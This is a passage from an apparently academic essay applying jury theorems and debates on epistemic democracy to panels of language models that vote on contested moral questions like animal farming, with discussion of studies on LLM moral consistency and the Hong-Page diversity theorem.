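The theorem does not require moral realism. It can also work with constructivism, conventionalism or majoritarianism, which all hold that human attitudes determine the correct answer, as long as those attitudes fix the answer before the panel votes. Horn, in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, says that no epistemic democrat thinks a policy can be right solely because of how the votes add up.

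If "wrong" meant "condemned by most members of this panel", a panel could never make a mistake, even if its members voted by flipping coins. A panel of one would be as reliable as a panel of a thousand, and two panels that reached opposite verdicts would both be right.

Majoritarianism comes close to this, but it leaves room for error because people can misjudge what their own values imply. A shopper who cares a lot about animals might call egg farming permissible because she pictures the hens in a meadow. If enough people make her mistake, the majority will vote against its own values.

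A single long reflection needs an independent standard too. If the correct answer were whatever a particular reflection concluded, that reflection could not be wrong, and there would be no point in comparing it with a panel. A constructivist can avoid this by defining the correct answer as the conclusion of an ideal reflection, one with full information and no errors of reasoning. The panel's vote and the long reflection are then two ways of estimating that conclusion, and either could be closer to it. This works only if ideal reflection would always reach the same conclusion, and Gloor thinks it might not.

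A decision between policies can be correct without a complete moral truth. Goodin and Spiekermann call a decision correct if it picks the best of the options on the agenda. A parliament that must either ban cages for hens or leave them legal can decide correctly even if the best policy of all, perhaps an end to egg farming, is not on the agenda.

### The argument from disagreement

Goodin and Spiekermann do not commit to one account of morality, but they are inclined to think that any of realism, conventionalism or majoritarianism would make the theorem relevant to politics. Schamberger objects that if realism is true, we should doubt that voters are competent. If conventionalism or majoritarianism is true, he argues, competence is easier to achieve, but many voters are not trying to give the answer that counts as correct.

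Williams (2025) observes in *Does this democracy work?* that epistemic democrats usually assess democratic decisions indirectly, by examining the inputs to an election. Schamberger examines the outputs instead. He concentrates on legislatures and makes an argument about realism.

1. If realism is true, moral facts do not keep changing, and they do not differ from one society to another.
2. If the theorem's conditions hold, large legislatures are almost always right. When 600 members each have a 0.55 chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time.
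3. So if realism is true and the conditions hold, democratic legislatures should nearly always agree with one another and with their own earlier decisions.
4. They do not. Some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused, and economic policy swings back and forth with elections.
5. So if realism is true, the conditions do not hold. Either legislators are no better than chance on average, or some other condition fails.

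Schamberger grants that Western democracies agree on much, including the abolition of slavery and freedom of religion. He also accepts that legislators may be competent in some countries and on some subjects. But he disputes the general claim that real democracies are very likely to decide correctly.

The two possibilities in his conclusion have very different implications for democracy. Suppose legislatures err independently and each is right with probability *q*. Two of them disagree when exactly one is right, which has probability 2q(1 − q).

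| Accuracy of each legislature | Share of questions on which two disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two legislatures that disagree on a third of all questions cannot both be nearly infallible. But two legislatures that are each right 80 per cent of the time would disagree about that often, as would two that are each right only 20 per cent of the time. The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem allows for the higher figure, since the newspapers and advisers that members of a parliament share will sometimes mislead most of them. Schamberger's argument is therefore strong against the claim that large democratic bodies are almost infallible, which Dietrich and Spiekermann had already given up, but much weaker as a reason to think that legislators are no better than chance.

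Disagreement also limits accuracy, whether or not the judgments are independent. When two legislatures give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has the same correct answer everywhere, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 per cent of such questions, their average accuracy is at most 85 per cent. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two legislatures that always agree could always be wrong.

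### Objections and replies

Schamberger considers the objection that an epistemic democrat could make a weaker claim, that democracies are right more often than other regimes, and point out that dictatorships and theocracies disagree with one another even more than democracies do. He accepts that democracies agree more, but thinks the theorem cannot support even the weaker claim while they still disagree so much. That seems too strict. Regimes that are right 80 per cent of the time disagree with one another less than regimes that are right 60 per cent of the time, so the greater agreement among democracies is some evidence that they are right more often, provided that both kinds of regime are better than chance.

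Democracies are also young, and they may converge as they mature. When Schamberger wrote, the number of countries with same-sex marriage was growing, and no parliament had reversed its own decision to allow it. He replies that civil rights may be a special case, since economic and social policy shows no such trend. Convergence also doesn't prove that the shared answer is correct. Many Western states moved towards tighter limits on immigration and asylum, and he doubts they were right to do so. His reason is that most political philosophers would presumably disapprove, but that only opposes one group's majority view to another's.

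Two of the votes that trouble epistemic democrats are the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016. Goodin and Spiekermann argue that politicians and social media spread so many lies before these votes that the theorem's conditions did not hold. Schamberger answers that populists have won in too many countries, over too long a period, for these votes to count as rare accidents.

Schamberger finds one objection most powerful, which is that realism allows the right policy to vary with circumstances. Lying is usually wrong but may be right when it saves a life. Similarly, legalising same-sex marriage might be a mistake in a country where it would set off a devastating backlash. Schamberger agrees that circumstances matter. A utilitarian, who judges policies by how far they satisfy people's preferences and interests, could support larger church subsidies in a religious country than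 in a secular one. But utilitarians who write about abortion, euthanasia or same-sex marriage rarely recommend opposite laws for different countries, partly because so much is at stake for the people directly affected.

Schamberger adds a thought experiment in which British members of parliament and members of the US Congress exchange seats for some years. They already know their new countries well and will settle there permanently, so they would have to live with their decisions. He expects the British politicians to raise American spending on health care and shorten most prison sentences. If American policies simply suited American circumstances, competent newcomers would leave them much as they were. His guess is plausible, though nobody can run the experiment. Schamberger concedes that a realist could escape his argument by holding that moral facts depend on very fine local details. But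 Goodin and Spiekermann would then have to give up the claim that their theory works with a broad range of views about morality.

The farming question is less exposed to this problem because it stipulates that people could eat well enough without animals. A herding community on land where no crops grow would be answering a different question, so its answer could differ without contradicting anyone.

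The right law might also depend on public acceptance, which varies between countries. If most people welcome a law, that is some reason to adopt it. Schamberger thinks this reason is too weak to justify a seriously unjust law, so it explains only small differences between countries' laws. If one country permits euthanasia and another punishes it, one of them has apparently adopted a bad or unjust law.

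The last objection is that politicians want to be re-elected and therefore follow public opinion. Schamberger replies that some of them must then be voting against what they believe is right, which breaks the theorem's requirement of sincere voting, and that the rest believe local values or majorities make a policy right, which makes them conventionalists or majoritarians.

### Voters answering different questions

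Competence looks easier to achieve under those two views. Legislators can consult opinion polls and social scientists, so they can probably judge better than chance what the community's norms recommend or what most people favour. But the theorem applies only if they also vote on that basis, and many do not. Some vote for what they take to be the national interest, some follow their consciences, as certain constitutions require, and others obey their party. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff called this the mixed-motivation problem. When motives are mixed, the vote shows what the norms recommend only if people with other aims happen to vote the same way, and Schamberger thinks such coincidences are probably rare.

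Average competence probably often stays above one half even when many legislators are not trying to follow the norms. On a yes-or-no question, a legislator who ignores the norms could still match them half the time by luck, and one who votes by conscience may do better, because people's consciences are shaped in large part by the norms they grew up with. Suppose 40 per cent of legislators try to follow the norms and succeed 80 per cent of the time, while the other 60 per cent match them half the time. Average competence is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. It drops below one half only if the second group matches the norms less than 30 per cent of the time.

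A vote can even succeed when every voter deliberately answers a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems in which each person judges what is correct for her, and the group's correct answer is the one that is correct for most people. Take the country where 60 per cent of people hold values that condemn animal farming, and ask everyone whether it is wrong by their own values. If each person has a 0.6 chance of judging this correctly, the expected share of votes for "wrong" is

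0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

With independent votes, a large enough electorate will almost certainly return "wrong", as the majoritarian standard requires.

Both groups must be about equally good at recognising what their values imply. Suppose the 60% of people whose values condemn farming know little about farms and judge correctly with probability 0.55, while the other 40% judge correctly with probability 0.8. The expected share of votes for "wrong" falls to 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41, and a large electorate reaches the incorrect verdict even though every voter is better than chance. Counting people equally also ignores how much the outcome matters to each of them, which the Encyclopedia gives as a reason to question the standard itself.

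Schamberger also raises an objection that applies even if the vote works perfectly. If most people in a country disapprove of same-sex marriage, a majoritarian has to call a ban there correct, and a conventionalist has to do the same if the country's norms condemn such marriages. Both can criticise a law for failing to match local opinion or norms, but neither can call the opinion or norms themselves unjust. By either standard, the free men of Aristotle's Athens may have been correct about slavery. MacAskill wanted a long reflection to find errors of this kind.

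### Telling every model which question to answer

Language models don't face re-election or party discipline, and whoever runs a panel can write the standard of correctness into every model's instructions. This removes much of the mixed-motivation problem. Specifying the standard is worthwhile because "Is it wrong?" is ambiguous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that ambiguous questions are often a bigger problem in politics than a lack of correct answers. In a presidential election, for example, voters may be choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

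Suppose that all thousand runs of a model, if asked precisely, would answer that animal farming is wrong in the realist sense and that local norms permit it. Asked only whether it is wrong, 700 runs answer yes in the realist sense, and 300 answer no because they take the question to be about local norms. The verdicts split 700 to 300 even though all the runs agree on both questions, and adding runs would only reproduce the split. A single run that reasoned at length might identify the ambiguity and answer both questions, but a count of one-word verdicts hides it.

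Clear instructions help, but a model may not follow them. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model told to disregard convention may still give the conventional answer. As a partial check, someone could ask the model whether slavery in ancient Athens was wrong, once under realism and once under conventionalism. If it answers "wrong" under realism and "permissible" under conventionalism, it can at least tell the two questions apart, though its "wrong" may only reflect present-day conventions.

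Under conventionalism or majoritarianism, researchers could measure the panel's competence directly by comparing its verdicts with good surveys, but they could then answer the moral question from the surveys alone. A panel can find mistakes shared by a whole society only if the standard of correctness is realist, or constructivist and based on ideal reflection. Telling models to apply such a standard does not make them competent at applying it.

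### Agreement among models

Schamberger's argument from disagreement would seem not to apply to an AI panel if models from different developers agreed on questions that divide parliaments. We would still need positive evidence that the panel is competent, and agreement is such evidence only if the models are more likely to agree when they are right than when they are wrong.

Suppose both answers about farming start out equally likely to be correct. If nine independent models each have a 0.6 chance of being right and all say "wrong", the probability that this is correct rises to about 97 per cent. Now suppose instead that the models learned from much the same text. They would all agree with probability 0.90 if that text leads to the correct answer and 0.85 if it leads to the incorrect one. Unanimity then raises the probability that they are right only from 50 per cent to

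0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the high error correlations that Kohli and others measured on factual and linguistic tasks suggest the second case is more realistic. Parliaments also influence one another, and some of their convergence on same-sex marriage may be imitation. But they answer to publics with different histories and languages, so their agreement is probably stronger evidence than agreement among models trained on largely the same data.

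Disagreement among models, like disagreement among parliaments, is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. The same is true when a developer's new model contradicts its old one. Developers could make agreement more informative by training models separately on the writings of different moral traditions and checking whether the models reach the same verdicts. The models might still converge on an error that the traditions share. Most traditions have allowed people to eat animals, for example, which may be such an error.

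## Whether anyone is better than chance at contested moral questions

Even if there is a correct answer to whether raising animals for food is wrong, voters may not be able to find it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund similarly asks why ordinary people should be any good at discovering the correct answers to political questions, if there are any. The usual reply is that they only need to be better than chance. This can be more demanding than it sounds, depending on how someone divides up the options and which questions they average over.

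### What counts as chance

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) compares a vote with a coin flip. A coin flip is fair, since no one has any influence over the result, and it costs far less than an election. Yet hardly anyone would accept government by coin flip. Estlund suggests that this is because we expect people's views to be at least somewhat more intelligent than a random choice.

Choosing at random is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. But voters who each do better than chance can still choose badly as a group. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) imagine four options, where each voter picks the right one with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong option with probability 0.4. A large electorate of these voters will almost certainly choose that wrong option.

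The way a ballot groups the options matters just as much. As with the farming question, if voters split 0.4 for the right answer and 0.3 for each of two wrong ones, the right answer wins a three-way vote. It loses by 0.6 to 0.4 in a yes-or-no vote that merges the two wrong answers.

Removing wrong options has the opposite effect from merging them. In another of Goodin and Estlund's examples, the right option gets 12 per cent of the vote and ten wrong ones get 8 per cent each. They imagine a run-off that eliminates the losing options one at a time. If voters redistribute themselves in the same proportions each time, the last round splits 60 to 40. The table also shows the result if the ballot merges the ten wrong options instead.

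| Ballot | Chance that a voter is right | Chance that a lottery is right | Verdict of a large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven options | 0.12 | 0.09 | Right |
| The right option against one wrong option | 0.60 | 0.50 | Right |
| The right option, yes or no | 0.12 | 0.50 | Wrong |

Whether voters are better than chance depends on both the voters and the ballot. For a panel of language models, whoever writes the prompt designs the ballot. Comparing specific positions two at a time is probably safer than setting one position against all the others, though it requires more votes.

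### Contested questions are a special class

A good record on moral questions in general is a poor guide to accuracy on the ones people want help with. Most moral questions, such as whether a nurse may steal from a sleeping patient, are easy, and nobody convenes a panel to settle them. Goodin and Estlund observe that we put an issue to a vote because there is a good case on both sides.

If one moral question in ten is contested, a voter who is right on 90 per cent of moral questions could still be wrong on every contested one.

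Choosing questions because thoughtful people disagree about them also means that their average competence on those questions must be close to one half, however wise they are about everything else. If a question counts as contested when they split no more unevenly than 55 to 45 on it, then between 45 and 55 per cent of them are right, whichever answer is correct. One person or model might do much better, but showing this would take further evidence.

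### Whether bias can make voters worse than a coin

Estlund argues that voters can be "dumber than a coin flip" if they share a systematic bias such as racism or sexism. When such voters decide on the rights of the people they are prejudiced against, they will tend to get the answer wrong, whereas a coin would be right half the time. Since political convictions tend to be connected, one prejudice may also make their judgment worse on other issues.

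Goodin and Spiekermann reply that it takes little to do better than chance. A person with no information and no inclinations votes at random and is right half the time. If she takes an interest in the matter or picks up something relevant in daily life, she should do slightly better. They find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than chance. They also hope that giving every adult a vote dilutes prejudice by making the electorate more diverse.

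Their reply treats ignorance as the main danger, but a misinformed voter can do worse than an ignorant one. Suppose 20 per cent of voters are well informed and right 90 per cent of the time, 50 per cent are ignorant and guess, and 30 per cent share a prejudice and are right only 20 per cent of the time. Average competence is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.49.

With these rates, the average falls below one half when prejudiced voters outnumber informed ones by more than four to three, however many ignorant voters there are.

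A wider franchise helps if it brings in people whose biases point the other way. Women, for example, had obvious reasons to reject some of the prejudices of all-male electorates. But animals can't vote on animal farming, and most human voters eat meat, so enlarging the electorate may do little to offset that bias. Language models may share it because they learned from the writings of the same population.

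A biased voter can be better than chance on average. Someone inclined to excuse common practices might be right 90 per cent of the time about practices that are permissible and 30 per cent of the time about those that are wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, she is right 60 per cent of the time overall. But she misses 70 per cent of the wrong practices, and those are the mistakes MacAskill hopes a long reflection would catch.

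### Inferring competence from the result

Goodin and Estlund concede that much can be said on both sides about whether voters do better than chance, and propose starting from the result instead. If many independent voters split 60 to 40, their average competence was about 0.6 or about 0.4. An observer can then ask which figure is more believable on that issue, rather than whether voters are competent in general. Margins differ between elections, so competence must vary from issue to issue, at least if people vote for what they think is true.

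With more than two options, the vote shares still limit what the voters' average competence could have been. If four options get 40, 30, 15 and 15 per cent of the vote, average competence was 0.40 if the leading option is correct and no more than 0.30 if it isn't.

Goodin and Estlund suggest that some people will choose between the two figures by applying a principle of charity, assuming that their fellow citizens are more likely to be right than wrong unless there is a special reason for doubt. Such people should find large majorities more persuasive than small ones, because it is hard for them to believe that voters were only 30 per cent likely to be right, but easy to believe that they were 49.9 per cent likely to be right instead of 50.1.

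Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose that an observer initially thinks either answer equally likely to be correct, and let f(v) be how plausible she finds an average competence of *v*. After a share *v* of a large electorate has voted for the winner, the probability that the winner is correct is

f(v) / [f(v) + f(1 − v)].

In the table, her initial opinions about competence follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only its centre differs between columns.

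| Split | Centre at 0.55 | Centre at 0.50 | Centre at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A lopsided vote therefore amplifies an observer's prior view of the voters. If she thought each voter slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a 90 to 10 result makes her almost certain that the majority is right, and if she thought each slightly more likely to be wrong, it makes her almost certain that the majority is wrong. If she had no view either way, she learns nothing about which answer is correct.

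A large majority can also be a reason to doubt that the voters were independent. Goodin and Estlund imagine an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black splitting 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. The votes probably tracked race rather than the truth. Goodin and Estlund also cite the US Senate's vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which split 98 per cent to 2. If the senators had voted independently, that split would suggest they were either 98 per cent or 2 per cent reliable about foreign policy, and neither is believable. More plausibly, they all relied on President Johnson's fabrications.

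Unlike human voters, repeated runs of a language model are commonly near-unanimous. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge each of nearly 3,000 everyday moral dilemmas three times, and it gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1 per cent of them. For a model this consistent, question-level competence (the chance that a run judges a given question correctly) has to be close to 1 or close to 0 on most questions. Neither value should be surprising in such a model, although a charitable reader of human elections might find it incredible that voters were almost always wrong about something.

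### Rewording the dilemma

Researchers cannot tell from the votes alone whether the voters do better than chance, so they look for indirect signs. One is whether a model gives the same verdict when a moral problem is reworded.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the stories, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten versions agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may be steadier.

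Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in a story or dropping a sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the models' verdicts, about as many as would be expected from their inconsistency on identical text. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. Third-person versions had a larger effect than first-person versions that dropped the forum's usual language.

Changes to the instructions mattered about as much. On dilemmas in their original wording, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 per cent. With no instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice, and the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 per cent. The 9 per cent figure is less certain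 because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and human readers often disagreed about how to sort them.

These changes limit how accurate the models can be, just as disagreement between legislatures limits the legislatures' accuracy. If a new point of view leaves the correct answer unchanged but alters 24.3 per cent of verdicts, average accuracy over the two versions is at most about 88 per cent. Where a model had first blamed only the narrator, a new point of view changed 42.3 per cent of verdicts, so the limit there is about 79 per cent.

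Point of view may be morally relevant, however. A reader can reasonably suspect that a person telling her own story has left something out, and trust a neutral narrator more. Moving the instructions gives no similar reason to change a judgment.

Small changes in wording can affect the models' judgments unpredictably. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. At first, three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers tried to make him look better by replacing his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

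Longer reasoning did not remove the problem, as four reasoning models still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. In the three whose reasoning van Nuenen and Sachdeva could read, verdicts matched across all three sets of instructions 76.2 per cent of the time if the model never rechecked its conclusion, but only 37.9 per cent if it rechecked under every set. Ambiguous dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the instability, so this difference is not evidence that rechecking does harm. But rechecking evidently did not lead the models to a stable answer.

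When a model answers the same wording of a question a thousand times, that wording influences every run, so the majority vote may only show how the model responds to that wording. Pooling verdicts across many wordings seems like an easy improvement, but it would also make the model look more consistent than it is.

### Rankings that appear only on average

Moral choices are transitive if, for example, someone who judges lying worse than stealing and stealing worse than trespassing also judges lying worse than trespassing. Without transitivity, no one can rank the options from worst to least bad. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for transitivity, using one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting someone's liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations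 of sanctity. Each model saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was worse.

Wasson and colleagues compared seven kinds of wrong, which make 21 pairs. They prepared six sets of descriptions, ranging from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets across all models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated samples.

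In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking, whereas deciding each of the 21 pairs by coin flip would produce a ranking in only about one set in 416. But the rankings were weak. Only eight sets had a probability of at least 0.9 for the higher-ranked wrong in every pair, and six of those came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Some of the consistency may also come from the order in which the options were presented. A model that always picked the first option would produce a perfect ranking if the pairs followed a fixed sequence, and swapping the options would reverse it. In one set, swapping them almost completely reversed the ranking given by xAI's Grok. Across the models, the swap changed the ranking, or where the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases.

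Once Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. But these averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

Averaging can create an order that was absent from the original judgments, as a small example shows. Each entry is the probability that a model judges the first of two wrongs to be worse than the second.

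| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second set reverses each comparison. Neither set gives a consistent ranking, but their average puts A above B and B above C.

Averaging over both orders is useful when a model has a real ranking and also a slight preference for whichever option comes first, because it removes that preference and leaves the ranking. But Wasson and colleagues' averages also mixed different descriptions, and in every set people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty. The models may have responded to severity rather than to the kind of wrong.

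All five models ran without extended reasoning, because their probabilities could not be read after they had deliberated. Nobody yet knows whether a long chain of reasoning would produce steadier rankings. Anyone who pools a panel's verdicts should keep the separate results for each wording, since a combined total can hide a model's lack of a settled view.

### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

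Wasson and colleagues use "moral competence" to mean the ability to weigh the values at stake, which is different from being likely to be right. A model could fail their test and still be right fairly often. If it judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, but the other two may be right.

Passing these consistency tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose a model's verdicts never change with the wording and its rankings are perfectly transitive. A second model that reversed every verdict would be equally stable, and its reversed rankings would be equally transitive. On any yes-or-no question exactly one of the two models is right, but the tests cannot show which. A 60 to 40 vote likewise cannot show whether the majority or the minority is right.

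Asking logically connected questions can work a little better. In the egg farm example, buying the eggs is wrong if and only if the hens suffer severely and such suffering matters more than people's enjoyment. Suppose the hens do suffer severely but their suffering matters less, so buying the eggs is not wrong. Someone who is wrong about all three points would say that the hens don't suffer severely, that such suffering matters more, and that buying the eggs is wrong, which is a contradiction. If a model gives consistent answers to many sets of questions like this, it is unlikely to be wrong about everything.

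But a model that gets only the second premise wrong and reasons well from there answers yes, yes and yes. Its answers are consistent, but its conclusion is wrong. A moral misconception learned in training would probably produce this pattern.

### Settled questions and human opinion

Another approach is to test models on questions that used to divide people and no longer do, such as whether slavery is wrong. Failing would be alarming, but passing is only weak evidence of good moral judgment, because models learn from text written after the question was settled and can repeat conclusions they would never have reached by themselves. A fairer test would use a model trained only on writing from before the question was settled. Even then, the model's success might not carry over to questions that are still open.

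Most tests compare models with people. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies from between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated language models' moral abilities. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers or experts, and 28 checked consistency. Nearly all used fixed collections of cases, which may have been in newer models' training data.

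Agreement with people measures how well a model predicts their opinions. Suppose the majority of people is right on 60 per cent of contested yes-or-no questions. A model that always copies the majority would score 100 per cent for agreement but be right only 60 per cent of the time, while a model that is always right would score 60 per cent. A developer who chose between them by score would pick the imitator, and training a model to score higher would push it towards the majority's mistakes.

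Snoswell and colleagues object that it is unclear which human opinion should be the standard. They think reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems beyond a certain complexity. Different ways of combining their judgments give different answer keys, and the combined judgments may contradict one another.

They also complain that nearly all the tests give the model a summary in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. The farming question does this too. It includes the facts that animals feel pain and that people could eat well enough without them, so a voter who would never have thought of either point may still give a sensible answer. A test based on such summaries could overestimate how well a model would judge a farm from its ordinary records.

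Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether a model is reasonable, rather than whether it reaches a single correct verdict. A reasonable model keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This test would be a sensible way to screen out bad advisers. But if thoughtful people disagree about animal farming, both "wrong" and "permissible" are presumably within the acceptable range, so a model could pass with either verdict.

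## The claim that diversity trumps ability

It is so hard to tell which moral judges are competent that it would be convenient if a panel's diversity mattered more than its members' competence. The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They concluded that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the best individuals, which they shortened to "diversity trumps ability". A brief to the US Supreme Court has cited the result, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore relies on it in her defence of democracy.

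Hong and Page's solvers take turns improving a single solution rather than voting. The result is therefore more relevant to a chain of reasoning that several models extend in turn than to a count of their verdicts.

### What the theorem assumes

A problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a rule that takes any solution as a starting point and either replaces it with another or leaves it alone. Its ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. When solvers work as a group, each starts from wherever the last one stopped, and they finish when no member can make a further change. The theorem also needs these assumptions:

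- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, no two solutions are equally good, and one is best.
- No solver ever replaces a solution with a worse one, and using the same solver twice in a row achieves no more than using it once.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move to a better one.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.
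- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with three solvers and four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows where each team ends up from each starting point.

| Team | From a | From b | From c | From d | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1, or any number of its copies | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
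| Solver 2 | a | c | c | d | 0.69 |
| Solver 3 | b | b | c | d | 0.69 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | c | c | c | d | 0.81 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | d | d | d | d | 1 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but it gets stuck at b, and so does every copy of it. Solver 2 is weaker but can move from b to c, and from there Solver 1 can reach d. Together, the two get from a to d.

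Solver 3 has the same ability as Solver 2 but adds nothing to Solver 1, because it can improve only solution a, and Solver 1 already makes the same improvement. A weaker partner helps only if it can make progress where the stronger one is stuck. Romaniega says that no group without Solver 1 can outperform it in this example. That is wrong by his own measure, since the two weaker solvers average 0.81 together, while Solver 1, the best individual solver, averages 0.75.

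According to the theorem, with probability 1 there are numbers N and N₁ such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ out of N other random draws. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains this with a six-sided die. Each face stands for a solver, and the first solver is the best. Fifty throws pick the random team, which almost certainly includes all six solvers. Ten thousand more throws supply candidates for the other team, which takes the best fifty. The first solver will come up about 1,700 times, so this team will consist entirely of copies of it.

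### Whether the theorem is trivial

Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, thinks the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. If every solution except the best can be improved by at least one solver, the whole pool working together must eventually reach the best one. If copies of a solver achieve no more than the solver alone, and no solver always succeeds, then copies of the best solver must sometimes fail. The conclusion follows from these two steps, and the probability theory only ensures that the two teams have the right members.

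She also objects to treating solvers as people. Ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, but ten human painters would probably divide up the walls. Romaniega similarly points out that, under the theorem's assumptions, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would get no further with a hard problem than one.

These objections weaken the practical advice that people have drawn from the theorem. Hong and Page imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants and must choose between the top 20 and a random 20. Romaniega replies that the theorem compares the single best applicant with a group big enough to include everyone needed to beat that applicant, not the top 20 with a random 20. Page accepted that if there are only 15 candidates, the best ten should outperform a random ten, because the best ten must be diverse.

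Hong and Page anticipated part of this criticism. They said that the best solvers are identical only in the simple version of their theorem, which has a finite number of solutions, and are merely similar in the general version. Romaniega answers that the general version gets this result by assuming that solvers cluster around the best one. The theorem assumes the empirical claim that the best performers think alike. This may well be true of many professions, and *The Logic of Diversity* explains it by saying that strong methods tend to use the same tricks and so get stuck in the same places.

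Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, defends the theorem. He thinks Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, and that she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. He has a point, because a short proof does not make a model worse. The example with three solvers is useful because anyone can follow it, and it shows how a group can succeed where its best member fails, though not how often this happens in real groups.

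One of Thompson's criticisms was that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties. Suppose b and c are equally good, one solver replaces b with c, another replaces c with b, and nobody can get from either to the best solution, d. Somebody can then always make a change, as Hong and Page required, but the group never reaches d. Kuehn proposed a rule for breaking ties, arguing that shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still manage to choose one. Romaniega correctly replies that choosing between b and c doesn't help anyone find d. The theorem holds if somebody can always make a strict improvement, as in the assumptions listed above.

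### Randomness or coverage

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which its defenders consider better evidence than the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using 2,000 points arranged in a ring, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Higher points represent better solutions. A solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 12, 4 and 5. This solver checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with steps of 4 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads higher. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

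The researchers compared the nine best solvers with nine chosen at random, with each team working in relay. Across 1,000 rings, the random teams averaged a height of 94.82 and the teams of top solvers 92.53. The random team won 97.6 per cent of the time.

Thompson also reproduced Hong and Page's original result, but she attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve algorithms. She argued that if diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should do better than random ones. She built teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Kuehn rejects most of her case but thinks this discussion of randomness has considerable value.

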